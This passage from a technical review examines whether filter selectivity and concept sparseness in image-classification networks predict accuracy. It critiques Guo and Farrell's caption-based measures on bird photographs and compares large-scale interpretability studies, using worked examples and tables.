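Even a network with plenty of filters might need some that respond to combinations of concepts. Suppose birds of species A have either a black crown or a yellow breast but never both, while birds of species B have both or neither. One filter detects black crowns and another detects yellow breasts, and each outputs 1 or 0. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two outputs can separate the species. If each feature alone raises the score from below the threshold to above it, the two together raise it further, so a bird with both is misclassified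 as species A.

A third filter that responds only when both concepts are present solves the problem. The score

crown + breast − 2 × both − 0.5

is positive for species A and negative for species B. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, use the same logic to explain why many neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of task variables. If two variables have ten values each, there are 100 combinations, but neurons that each respond to one variable can provide at most 19 dimensions for telling them apart.

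This is an argument against having only single-concept filters, but not against class selectivity. The third filter responds only to species B, so its class selectivity index is 1.

More dimensions can also make a classifier worse. Fusi and colleagues note that a classifier trained on few examples may rely on random variation in irrelevant directions and then misclassify new examples. *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) analysed this conflict in a three-stage model. Inputs from different sources, such as a stimulus and its context, feed into a layer of units through random connections. Each unit responds if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and a linear readout learns to classify the resulting patterns. Raising the threshold lowers the coding level, the fraction of inputs to which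 a unit responds.

The readout has to treat noisy copies of an input alike (generalization) and separate similar inputs that belong to different classes (discrimination). The table shows the calculated effect of the coding level on both in a layer of 500 units, with inputs of +1s and −1s and weights drawn from a bell curve. The noisy copy matches the original on 80 per cent of its values, and the input from a different class matches it on 75 per cent.

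| Coding level | Units active for the original | Of these, active for the noisy copy | Of these, active for the different input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 176 | 167 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | 16 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At 50 per cent, the noisy copy and the different input activate nearly the same number of the original units, so they are hard to tell apart. At 1 per cent, the relative difference is larger, but on average fewer than one of the original five units still responds to the noisy copy. Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level depended on the task but was close to 10 per cent in the realistic cases they analysed. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* gives a similar explanation for how flies encode smells. If each smell activated just one of a fly's roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells, the fly could encode at most 2,000 smells and would miss a smell whenever the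 cell for it failed to respond.

We have less reason to expect 10 per cent to be best for a trained vision network. Babadi and Sompolinsky showed in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* that random connections amplify noise, and more so when the code is sparser. With structured connections, very sparse codes become useful.

DeCostanzo, Fung and Fukai (2019), in *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations*, found that even a crude form of learning lowered the optimal coding level in a simulation. They started with a random layer of 500 units and repeatedly replaced the 30 per cent with the weakest output weights. After 128 rounds, errors had fallen at every coding level they tested. The units in AlexNet were also trained, so activity above 10 per cent in conv5 and fc6 doesn't show that the network would benefit from a sparser code.

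The trade-off concerns how often units respond, which can stay the same while their selectivity changes. Rust and DiCarlo (2012) compared two stages of the monkey visual system in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*. Neurons at the later stage were more selective for combinations of image features, but also more tolerant of changes in an object's position, size and background. Greater selectivity makes responses rarer, but the greater tolerance offset this, so sparseness stayed constant.

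### Equal accuracy with different selectivity

Accuracy need not depend on selectivity. Suppose one network has two filters whose average responses are 3 and 1 to goldfinches, and 1 and 3 to sparrows. In a second network, the averages are 101 and 99 to goldfinches, and 99 and 101 to sparrows. Subtracting the second filter's response from the first's gives an average of +2 for goldfinches and −2 for sparrows in both networks. If each filter's responses vary independently around these averages, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that uses the sign of this difference is right 92 per cent of the time in either network. Yet each filter's class selectivity index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5 in the first network and (101 − 99) / (101 + 99) = 0.01 in the second.

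Selectivity doesn't determine accuracy either. If the standard deviation in the first network rises from 1 to 4, accuracy drops to 64 per cent, but the index stays at 0.5 because it uses only the averages.

Brain recordings show that a population of neurons can carry information that the selectivity of single neurons does not reveal. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed prefrontal neurons in monkeys performing a memory task. They could still decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. The population's activity also had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

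However, training may rarely produce networks like the second one. ReLU acts on each filter separately and has no effect on a filter whose responses stay near 100. Training may therefore keep responses near zero in networks that depend on the non-linearity, and this may line up features with individual filters. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues supports this, since the original filters matched far more concepts than random mixtures of them did.

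Elhage and colleagues observed both outcomes in their small networks. When the task was only to reproduce the input and the hidden units had adjustable constants, training made all the constants positive. This kept the units in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged, much as adding 98 to both filters does in the example. When the task was to compute absolute values, which requires ReLU, common features lined up with individual units.

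Selectivity may therefore help predict accuracy in practice, but the size and direction of the relation depend on the task and the training. Selectivity can also move from single units into combinations of units. The geometry of a class's responses across the whole layer may be more informative, as Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found when they compared it with activation sparsity in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*.

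### Predictions for the experiments

The arguments lead to different predictions for each kind of evidence:

| Argument | Relation with accuracy across networks | Effect of forcing a change | Errors on individual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | None while useful concepts far outnumber units; positive across widths once there are nearly enough units | More selectivity lowers accuracy if the width stays the same | More likely when concepts that share units occur together |
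| Generalization and discrimination | Hump-shaped for activation sparsity | Hump-shaped | Confusion of similar classes if activity is too dense; missed unusual examples if it is too sparse |
| Equivalent codes | No necessary relation | None if later layers can compensate | Not predictable from selectivity alone |

Under the capacity argument, selectivity could correlate positively with accuracy across networks even if forcing a network to be more selective reduced its accuracy. If accuracy peaks at an intermediate level of sparsity, networks that all fall on one side of the peak would show only a positive or a negative relation. Networks close to the peak would show a flat one, as they would if selectivity had no effect. Experiments therefore need to cover a wide range of sparsity.

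The predictions also depend on the layer and the number of classes. The last layer has 512 filters for 200 bird species, enough for each species to have its own, so class selectivity should not lower accuracy there through a shortage of filters. The same layer would have too few filters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In early layers, forcing each filter to respond to a single species should do more harm, because the network uses the same edges and colours to recognise many species.

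## The study that proposed the two measures

Network Dissection gives each filter at most one label. Guo and Farrell thought this too simple, because one filter can respond to several concepts and several filters can respond to the same one. They instead gave each filter a set of probabilities over thousands of visual attributes. They presented the method at a computer vision workshop in January 2022. Guo, Anderson and colleagues had already described most of it in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (2019), but had not measured selectivity or sparseness.

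### From captions to a filter-attribute distribution

The attributes come from captions that people wrote for the photographs in CUB, five per photograph by Guo and Farrell's count. A program splits each caption into words, identifies the parts of speech and extracts adjective-noun phrases, such as "orange beak". This produced 9,649 attributes. CUB's own list of 312 attributes may be more accurate, as Guo and Farrell acknowledge, but the captions are more varied and detailed.

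Many of the phrases overlap, such as "grey head" and "gray head" in the published explanations. These near-duplicates make a filter look less selective than it is. Guo and colleagues leave grouping similar phrases to future work.

The calculation for a filter f and an attribute t starts from Bayes' rule:

p(t | f) ∝ p(f | t) · p(t)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior, p(t), measures how informative an attribute is before anyone looks at the filter. Guo and Farrell use TF/IDF, a standard weighting from text search. Term frequency (TF) is the number of times a phrase occurs in one photograph's captions. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is the logarithm of the ratio of all caption files to those that contain the phrase. With natural logarithms, a phrase in half of the files gets an IDF of 0.69, and one in a hundredth of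 the files gets 4.6. A common phrase such as "small bird" therefore counts for less than a rarer one such as "orange beak".

The likelihood, p(f | t), is harder to estimate because the network takes photographs as input, not phrases. So when a photograph's captions mention an attribute, the study treats the filter's average activation on that photograph as evidence that the filter represents the attribute.

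All attributes of a photograph receive the same credit, even if the activation map highlights only the bird's head. Guo and Farrell acknowledge this weakness and rely on the other photographs to correct it. If a filter detects black crowns, the black crown gets credit from every bird that has one, while yellow breasts and striped breasts get credit from only some of those birds. But adding photographs can't separate two attributes that always occur together.

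### Sum or product

Guo and Farrell are inconsistent about how to combine the photographs. Their main equations multiply the activations of all photographs that have the attribute, but a formula in the text between them adds the activations up. The choice can change what a filter appears to represent. Suppose a black-crown filter has these average activations on four photographs, and that in photograph 3 the bird is too small for the filter to respond:

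| Photograph | Attributes in the captions | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | black crown, yellow breast | 6 |
| 2 | black crown, striped breast | 4 |
| 3 | black crown, long bill | 0 |
| 4 | yellow breast, long bill | 1 |

With equal priors, the attributes score as follows. The last column shows the average activation over the photographs that have the attribute.

| Attribute | Sum | Product | Average |
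|---|---|---|---|
| Black crown | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Yellow breast | 7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Striped breast | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long bill | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *Entropy of the shares (bits)* | *1.69* | *0.97* | *1.77* |

A single photograph with no response makes the product zero, which rules out the correct answer. Since ReLU often produces zeros, a product over thousands of photographs would eliminate most common attributes. Guo and colleagues use sums throughout, so the published results probably come from sums too.

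A sum has the different drawback of favouring common phrases. A filter that responds equally to every photograph represents nothing in particular, but if term frequency is the same for all phrases, a phrase that occurs in D of N photographs scores D · ln(N/D) for that filter. In a set of 5,994 photographs, a phrase that occurs in 1,000 scores 1,791 and one that occurs in 100 scores 409. The IDF weighting only partly offsets the difference in frequency, and the score rises until a phrase occurs in about 37 per cent of photographs.

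The average would remove this advantage, and it also follows from the ordinary rules of probability as the value of p(f | t) if all photographs with the attribute are equally likely. But the average is unreliable for rare phrases. In the example, it ranks "striped breast" first based on one photograph.

Researchers have also corrected for common phrases in other ways. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) chooses descriptions of neurons by pointwise mutual information, which compares how likely people are to use a description for a neuron's top image regions with how likely they are to use it for any neuron. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the correlation between a filter's activations and a concept's labels, which also takes into account photographs without the concept. With this measure, a filter that responds equally to everything scores zero for every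 concept.

### Do the distributions describe the filters?

Guo and Farrell recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The raters saw a filter's five most probable attributes next to the photographs that activated it most, and selected the attributes that were present in most of the highlighted regions. They selected 80.1 per cent of the attributes overall. The rate was 93.9 per cent for the most probable attribute, 89.8 per cent for the third and 53.2 per cent for the fifth.

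The study did not include a control in which raters judged random attributes or the most common ones. Many birds have short beaks, so raters might accept "short beak" for filters that have nothing to do with beaks.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the filters' probability distributions over attributes could be used to locate an attribute in a photograph. They added up the activation maps of all filters, weighting each map by its filter's probability for that attribute, and checked whether the highest point lay within a tenth of the bird's size of the correct body part. It did in 12.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.1 per cent for random locations and 8.5 per cent when the weights were the same for every attribute. The distributions therefore contain some information about attributes, but most of the method's advantage over chance does not depend on that information.

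### Selectivity in three networks

Guo and Farrell measure a filter's selectivity by the entropy of its filter-attribute distribution. Four attributes with equal probabilities give 2 bits. If the probabilities were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be

−0.97 · log₂ 0.97 − 3 · 0.01 · log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

Most of that comes from the three unlikely attributes. With 9,649 attributes, the maximum is 13.2 bits, and thousands of small probabilities can affect the result far more than the few top attributes, which were the only ones tested with human ratings.

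They compared the last convolutional layers of three residual networks of increasing depth. Accuracy on CUB was 73.2 per cent for ResNet-18, 81.6 per cent for ResNet-50 and 83.4 per cent for ResNet-152. ResNet-18 had the highest entropy and so the least selective filters. ResNet-50 had more strongly selective filters than ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 was more accurate.

Guo and Farrell nevertheless conclude that, generally, "better models have higher filter selectivity". They tested three networks, and in two of the three possible pairs, the more accurate network was also the more selective. If selectivity were unrelated to accuracy, at least two pairs would fit this pattern half the time. All three would fit it one time in six, so three networks were too few to give strong evidence.

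ResNet-18 also has a narrower last layer, with 512 filters compared with 2,048 in each of the other two networks. Under the capacity argument, selectivity can rise with width, so this difference could explain the results for both pairs that fit the conclusion. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, the only pair with equal width, contradict the conclusion.

We also don't know how large the differences in selectivity were, because Guo and Farrell show the entropies only in plots. They report one accuracy for each design and don't mention repeated training runs, which would show how much selectivity varies between copies of the same network. They don't test whether a filter is more selective than expected by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) includes such a test for networks that process tables of data. It defines a neuron's selectivity for a concept as that concept's share of the neuron's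 total association with all concepts, and derives the distribution of this value for a neuron with no real association.

Guo and Farrell also measured ResNet-18 before training and after 1, 2 and 50 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training photographs. The network had fewer selective filters before training than later on. In their results section, they report that selectivity was "not strictly increasing" during training, but in their conclusion they write that it increases, without this qualification. They give no accuracies for the intermediate stages, so readers can't tell whether selectivity and accuracy rose together.

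It is also unclear whether "before training" means before any training or only before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on birds after it had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. If the ResNet-18 was also pretrained, the snapshots show how fine-tuning changes selectivity, not how selectivity first develops. Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning in AlexNet.

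### Counting the filters that carry a concept

Guo and Farrell measure a concept's sparseness by counting the filters that have it in their top ten, apparently meaning the ten most probable attributes in each filter's distribution. "Black crown" had the highest count, with 179 filters, followed by "long neck" with 149. A higher count means a concept is less sparse in the usual sense, so "black crown" is their least sparse concept.

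They don't say which network these counts come from. The 179 filters would be 35 per cent of the last layer in ResNet-18 and just under 9 per cent in the other two networks.

"Black crown" is also the most frequent attribute in the captions. It may come first because many filters detect black crowns, which would help tell birds apart, or because sums favour common phrases. Even a filter that responded equally to every photograph would have common phrases in its top ten. Shuffling the captions among the photographs and repeating the count would show how many of the 179 filters could be explained by frequency alone.

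The top-ten rule also gives every filter ten concepts, however selective the filter is. A filter that detected only black crowns would still get nine other concepts. Raters accepted only about half of the attributes ranked fifth, and nobody rated those ranked sixth to tenth.

Guo and Farrell report that during training the total number of concepts fell while the number of filters per concept rose. Under the top-ten rule, these are the same change, because the number of places is fixed. ResNet-18 has 512 filters with ten places each, or 5,120 places. If 1,000 concepts fill them, each concept has 5.12 filters on average. If the number of concepts falls to 800, the average has to rise to 6.4.

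The number of concepts rose with accuracy from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. The first increase is hard to interpret because ResNet-50 has four times as many places to fill as ResNet-18. The second is more informative because ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have the same width, with 20,480 places each. Since ResNet-152 has more concepts, it must have fewer filters per concept on average than ResNet-50.

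The more accurate of these two equally wide networks therefore has the sparser concepts, in the usual sense of "sparse". But concepts became less sparse during training, when accuracy presumably rose. So we can't tell from these results which of two networks is more accurate if we know only which has sparser concepts.

### Deleting filters one at a time

Guo and Farrell also compared filters within a network. They deleted the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time, without retraining, and measured the change in the number of photographs the network classified correctly. A typical deletion raised or lowered that number by at most about five. If they used CUB's test set, which has 5,794 photographs according to *Maximum Entropy Regularization and Chinese Text Recognition* (2020), five photographs are less than 0.1 per cent of it.

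The largest losses came from deleting some of the least selective filters. Deleting a strongly selective filter was less likely to reduce performance. Guo and Farrell describe this as surprising, but they do not cite Morcos and colleagues, who had already studied class selectivity and deletion in 2018. The caption of Guo and Farrell's scatter plot defines importance as inversely proportional to the number of photographs lost. Their text defines it the opposite way, and only that definition fits their conclusion.

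They suggest that important filters encode rare concepts, while unimportant ones encode concepts that many other filters share. Their example is the most selective filter, which encodes "yellow crown", "black throat" and "black cheek patch". Many other filters also encode these concepts, so the network could work without this one. The explanation is plausible, but one example is weak support for it. They could test it better by using their own counts to check whether deleting a filter does less damage when many other filters encode the same concepts.

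Another possible explanation is that unselective filters respond to more photographs. Deleting a filter can change a prediction only if the filter was active. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so a filter that responds to one species can affect about 29 predictions, while a filter that responds to every bird can affect all 5,794. To separate selectivity from this effect, Guo and Farrell would have had to compare filters that are active equally often.

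Even if unselective filters matter more within a network, more accurate networks could still have more selective filters on average.

### Explaining individual errors

To examine errors, Guo and Farrell use the filter-attribute distributions to explain single predictions. Each filter i adds w(i,c)·a(i) to the score of a species c, as in the formula for the last layer. The method divides that contribution among the attributes according to the filter's distribution and adds up the results:

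strength(t) = p(t | 1)·w(1,c)·a(1) + p(t | 2)·w(2,c)·a(2) + …

Suppose one filter contributes 1.5 to the goldfinch score, with a distribution of 0.8 for "black crown" and 0.2 for "yellow breast". Another contributes 2, with 0.1 for the crown and 0.9 for the breast. The crown then gets 1.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.4 and the breast gets 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.1, so the explanation lists the yellow breast first. The top attributes fill a fixed template, "This is a … because it has …".

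The published equation again has a product where this formula has a sum. With a product, a single inactive filter would reduce every attribute to zero. Classifier weights also can't serve directly as probabilities, because they can be negative. Guo and colleagues apply a normalization function at this step without defining it.

Guo and colleagues argue that filters with several meanings need not make the explanations ambiguous. If one filter responds to both blue and black heads and another only to blue heads, then activity in the first alone should indicate a black head. But adding up the contributions doesn't rule out a blue head, because the inactive filter adds nothing and the active one still supports both colours.

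When the network makes an error, the method can generate one sentence for the predicted species and one for the labelled species. Guo and Farrell use such pairs to illustrate three kinds of error. Guo and colleagues described the same three cases earlier and print the sentences in full.

In the first case, the network mistook a tree sparrow for a chipping sparrow. Both sentences mention a white breast, a short beak and a brown and red crown. The only difference is that the tree sparrow's sentence has "black throat" and the chipping sparrow's has "long tail", so Guo and Farrell conclude that the network wrongly treated a long tail as a distinguishing feature. They explain that the real differences include the colour of the stripe through the eye, a spot on the breast and a two-coloured bill, which neither sentence mentions. Guo and Farrell call the failure to find the right features the most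 common source of errors in the dataset, but they don't give a count.

The network labelled a seaside sparrow as a blue grosbeak in the second photograph, which was of poor quality. The sentence for the grosbeak includes a blue head and a brown and blue crown. Guo and Farrell infer that the poor image quality activated filters for blue heads and crowns. They do not report checking whether the prediction changed with a clearer version of the photograph or with those filters deleted.

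The third error was in the dataset. The network predicted a yellow warbler, and its explanation included a yellow crown and a yellow head. The photograph was labelled a yellow-bellied flycatcher, but a bird expert agreed with the network. Guo and Farrell cite an estimate that about 4 per cent of CUB's labels are wrong. If the rate is the same in the test set, about 230 of its photographs are mislabelled. ResNet-50 gets about 1,070 wrong, so bad labels could account for up to roughly a fifth of its measured errors. The network may be right in those cases, so no property of its filters could reveal a failure.

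Guo and Farrell did not use selectivity or sparseness in this analysis. They already knew which predictions were wrong and then read the sentences for clues. The sentences rely on the same filter-attribute distributions as the two measures, but they did not calculate whether the filters active in these photographs were unusually unselective, or whether the misread concepts depended on few filters.

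Raters also judged the top five attributes given for individual photographs. They accepted 76.3 per cent of the attributes as accurate when the network had classified the photograph correctly and 73.8 per cent when it had not, a difference of about an eighth of an attribute per photograph. Guo and Farrell take this gap as a sign that the network learns better features for its correct predictions. The gap would be almost useless for predicting individual errors, and using it would require a person to check every photograph.

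Guo and colleagues also compared the sentences automatically and found a difference in the same direction. They scored each generated sentence with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches reference texts, in this case the human captions. The average score was 0.415 for correct predictions and 0.381 for wrong ones. They give only averages, which don't show how much the two groups overlap.

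### Later work

Later researchers do not seem to have repeated Guo and Farrell's measurements of selectivity and sparseness, on birds or anything else. When *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) discusses whether selectivity improves performance, it relies on work by Bau, Morcos, Leavitt and their colleagues and concludes that selectivity is not necessary.

Later research has used other methods to describe filters in words. In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, Yang, Kim and Joo (2022) trained a second network to produce the descriptions. They considered Network Dissection the only applicable filter-level method to compare with. They found that descriptions were very poor when they used one filter's activations and suppressed all the others, and they suspect the reason is that many filters capture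 a feature jointly. If so, that would also limit how much a separate distribution for each filter can explain.

*Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (2021) also links filters to phrases and tests them on birds, but doesn't cite the earlier version of the method. Its two measures, homogeneity and singleness, depend on where a filter responds. Homogeneity is the largest share of a filter's activating images in which it responds to the same body part, and singleness is high when the filter's region covers only one part. Guo and Farrell ignore location and give equal credit to every attribute of a photograph. *FaCT* (2025) applies the same formula as their entropy measure to class labels, to separate concepts specific to one class from concepts that many classes share.

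The closest successor to the textual explanations is *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which does not cite Guo and Farrell either. It also gives each filter a meaning and weights that meaning by the filter's activation and its importance for the predicted class. But it gets the meanings from CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, so no one has to label the photographs. For each filter, it finds the direction in CLIP's output that best separates the images that activate the filter most from those that activate it least.

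Zhao and colleagues tested the explanations on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls. One classifier had learned to recognise shape and another colour, so the correct explanation was known in advance. The top word was correct for all 100 test pictures with each classifier. The same check isn't possible with bird photographs, because nobody knows beforehand which features a network uses to recognise a species.

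## Comparisons across many trained networks

With only three networks, Guo and Farrell could not separate the effect of selectivity from the effect of width. Other studies compare more networks, in one case 835, but a larger number alone doesn't isolate the effect of selectivity, because networks that differ in selectivity usually differ in other ways that could also explain a difference in accuracy.

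### What else differs between two networks

The table shows six invented networks. Three have narrow last layers and three have wide ones.

| Network | Filters in last layer | Average selectivity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 0.30 | 76 |
| B | 512 | 0.35 | 75 |
| C | 512 | 0.40 | 74 |
| D | 2,048 | 0.60 | 84 |
| E | 2,048 | 0.65 | 83 |
| F | 2,048 | 0.70 | 82 |

Across all six networks, the correlation between selectivity and accuracy is 0.89, but it is −1 within both the three narrow networks and the three wide ones. Choosing the more selective of two equally wide networks, as the overall correlation suggests, would therefore always give the less accurate one.

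Width is a confounder here, meaning a third factor that affects both quantities being compared. Architecture can also be a confounder, because newer designs are more accurate and contain different types of layer. The training recipe can be one too. It includes the number of passes through the data, the size of each weight update (the learning rate) and any penalty on large weights (weight decay).

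The difficulty of the task can also affect how sparse a network is. For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3-by-3 blocks of weights from 647 trained networks and counted the blocks in which every weight was close to zero. When they trained identical networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 tiny photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, the networks for the easier ten-class task had more near-zero blocks. This is sparsity of weights, not of activations or concepts, but it shows how a statistic can reflect a network's size relative to its task.

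Researchers can deal with a confounder by comparing networks that have the same value of it, or by finding unusual networks in which the confounder and the measure don't follow their usual relationship.

### Counting concept detectors

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to count the concepts with at least one detector in the last convolutional layer of each network. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The number of filters could explain part of the difference, since ResNet-152 has 2,048 in that layer and AlexNet has 256. It can't explain the whole ranking, because VGG-16 has half as many filters as GoogLeNet but ranked above it.

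They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features for a new task, recognising 40 kinds of human action, and compared its accuracy with the number of object concepts that had a detector in that network. The correlation was positive, but the networks formed two clusters, much like those in the invented table. One cluster contained networks trained with human labels, and the other contained networks trained without them, for example by putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. The labels could have produced both the object detectors and the better features.

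A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet was the most accurate network on the new task, although the same design trained on photographs of scenes had more object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends both on how many concepts a network detects and on whether those concepts suit the new task.

Their comparisons within a single design avoid some of these problems. They trained AlexNet three times to recognise scenes, starting from different random weights each time. Each copy reached about 50.0 per cent accuracy and had a similar number of detectors. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised accuracy to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

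Another variant had no fully connected layers and a conv5 layer three times as wide, with 768 filters instead of 256. Many more concepts had detectors in this variant, although its accuracy was half a point lower than the standard version's. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 filters, added few new concepts. So the number of detectors can change a lot while accuracy hardly changes, and width alone may be enough to change the number of detectors.

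### What people can tell about a unit

Several large comparisons measure interpretability, which is how well people can work out what a unit responds to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly, then asked them which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

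A unit can score high on this test without being selective. A filter that responds to anything striped is easy to understand, but its class selectivity index may be low because stripes occur in many classes. A filter that responds equally to three of 200 bird species and not to the rest has an index of 0.98, but people may not see what the three species have in common if they look nothing alike. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how few images a unit responds to and how easy it is to interpret.

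Researchers tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks had from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. When the examples were real photographs, all the networks had interpretability scores of around 80 per cent, with no relation to accuracy. When the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit, scores were lower and declined as accuracy rose.

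The scores also depended on the use of extreme images. A harder version of the task, run on two of the networks, took the new images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and chose the weakly activating images in the same way. Performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People had understood a unit's strongest responses but not its ordinary ones. Precision has the same weakness as a measure of selectivity, because it describes a unit's strongest responses and not its ordinary ones.

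### An automatic score for 835 networks

Using human participants to test every unit in a network is too expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two images would look to a person.

For each new image q, the method calculates s(q, E), its average similarity to a set of example images E. With E⁺ for the strongly activating examples, E⁻ for the weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ for the two new images, it calculates

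d(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ(α · (d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how quickly that probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the strongly activating image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then d(q⁺) = 0.3 and d(q⁻) = −0.1, a difference of 0.4. With an illustrative α of 5, the probability of a correct answer is σ(2) = 0.88. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tests.

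Zimmermann and colleagues set α using 5 per cent of the units with human scores and compared the automatic scores with the human ones. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units. They estimate that 0.82 is the highest correlation possible for single units, because the human scores contain random error.

They also made predictions before collecting new human data. From the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 with the highest automatic scores ("easy") and the 42 with the lowest ("hard") in each network. They predicted average human scores of 0.99 for the easy units, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hard ones. In tests with 236 people, the easy units scored higher than randomly chosen units and the hard units scored lower. The correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.85, though choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

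They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have units that were less interpretable. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was about −0.5, so a straight line accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between networks.

Most of the variation came from the units that were hardest to interpret. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, but some networks had a large group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5. A lower average can therefore mean that a network has more uninterpretable units, while the rest are as clear as those in other networks.

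The 835 networks differ in design and training data, and the correlation pools them all. Units in linear and convolutional layers had higher scores than those in normalization layers, so a network's average depends partly on which types of layer it contains. Wider layers also had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalization layers. But Zimmermann and colleagues calculated both correlations from only five group averages, which hides the variation within groups. They note that width may correlate with other properties, such as a layer's depth.

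To remove differences in design, they followed one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined while accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, which helps identify fish, and later replaces them with complex ones that people find harder to recognise. This correlation is weak evidence of a causal link because any two quantities that change steadily with time will correlate.

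Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the human test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer because they could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out one answer.

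ResNet-50 originally scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80 per cent. Against the new baselines, the transformer did better, scoring 27 points above its baseline while ResNet-50 scored 23 above its own. The automatic score may have the same flaw, since its formula also gives a higher score for a mismatch with the weak examples. Part of its correlation with accuracy could therefore come from differences in how easy it is to eliminate a wrong answer.

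Colin and colleagues devised two tests without this shortcut. People either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis used about 13,400 responses. In the clicking test, where chance is 50, the best network scored 86 and had been trained on ImageNet labels. Four networks of similar size with broader training, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80.

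Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any task they examined, but with only six networks, even a strong correlation can fail a significance test. For example, a correlation of 0.80 between two of their interpretability measures narrowly missed the usual threshold. Across these networks, features that responded to a small part of the image were easier to interpret. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relation of that kind across individual units.

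The negative correlation across 835 networks is evidence against the idea that accurate networks have clearer units. It doesn't conflict directly with Guo and Farrell's claim about selectivity, because a unit can become harder to recognise without responding to more classes.

### Selectivity combined with invariance

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used a measure much closer to filter selectivity. They trained networks to recognise both an object and its viewing angle, and asked whether a network that had seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side could recognise the first car from the side.

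One of their datasets contains computer-generated street scenes with five car models, each shown from five ranges of angles, which gives 25 combinations. They held back five combinations, so that each car and each angle range was missing once, and trained networks on some or all of the other 20. The total number of training images stayed the same, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

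For every unit, they calculated the average response to each combination and rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. A unit's selectivity for cars, S, is the class selectivity index with the five cars as the classes. Invariance to angle, I, depends on how much the response to the preferred car varies:

I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

The specialization score is √(S · I). For units more selective for angle than for car, the calculation is the same but with angle and car swapped.

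The next table shows two invented units that prefer the same car, with three angles for simplicity. Both respond with 0.2 to every other car at every angle.

| Unit | Front | Diagonal | Side | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| V | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 |

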